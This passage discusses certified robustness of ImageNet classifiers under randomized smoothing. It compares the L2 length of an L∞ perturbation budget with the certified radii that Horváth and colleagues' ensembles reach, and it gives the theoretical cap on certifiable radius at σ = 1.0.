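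On ImageNet, the certified radii fall much further short of the tested budgets. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change with an L2 length of up to 6.1. The best of Horváth and colleagues' three-member ensembles certified 21.2% of pictures at an L2 radius of 3.0. With their noise level of σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, even a perfect ensemble could not certify a radius above about 3.8.
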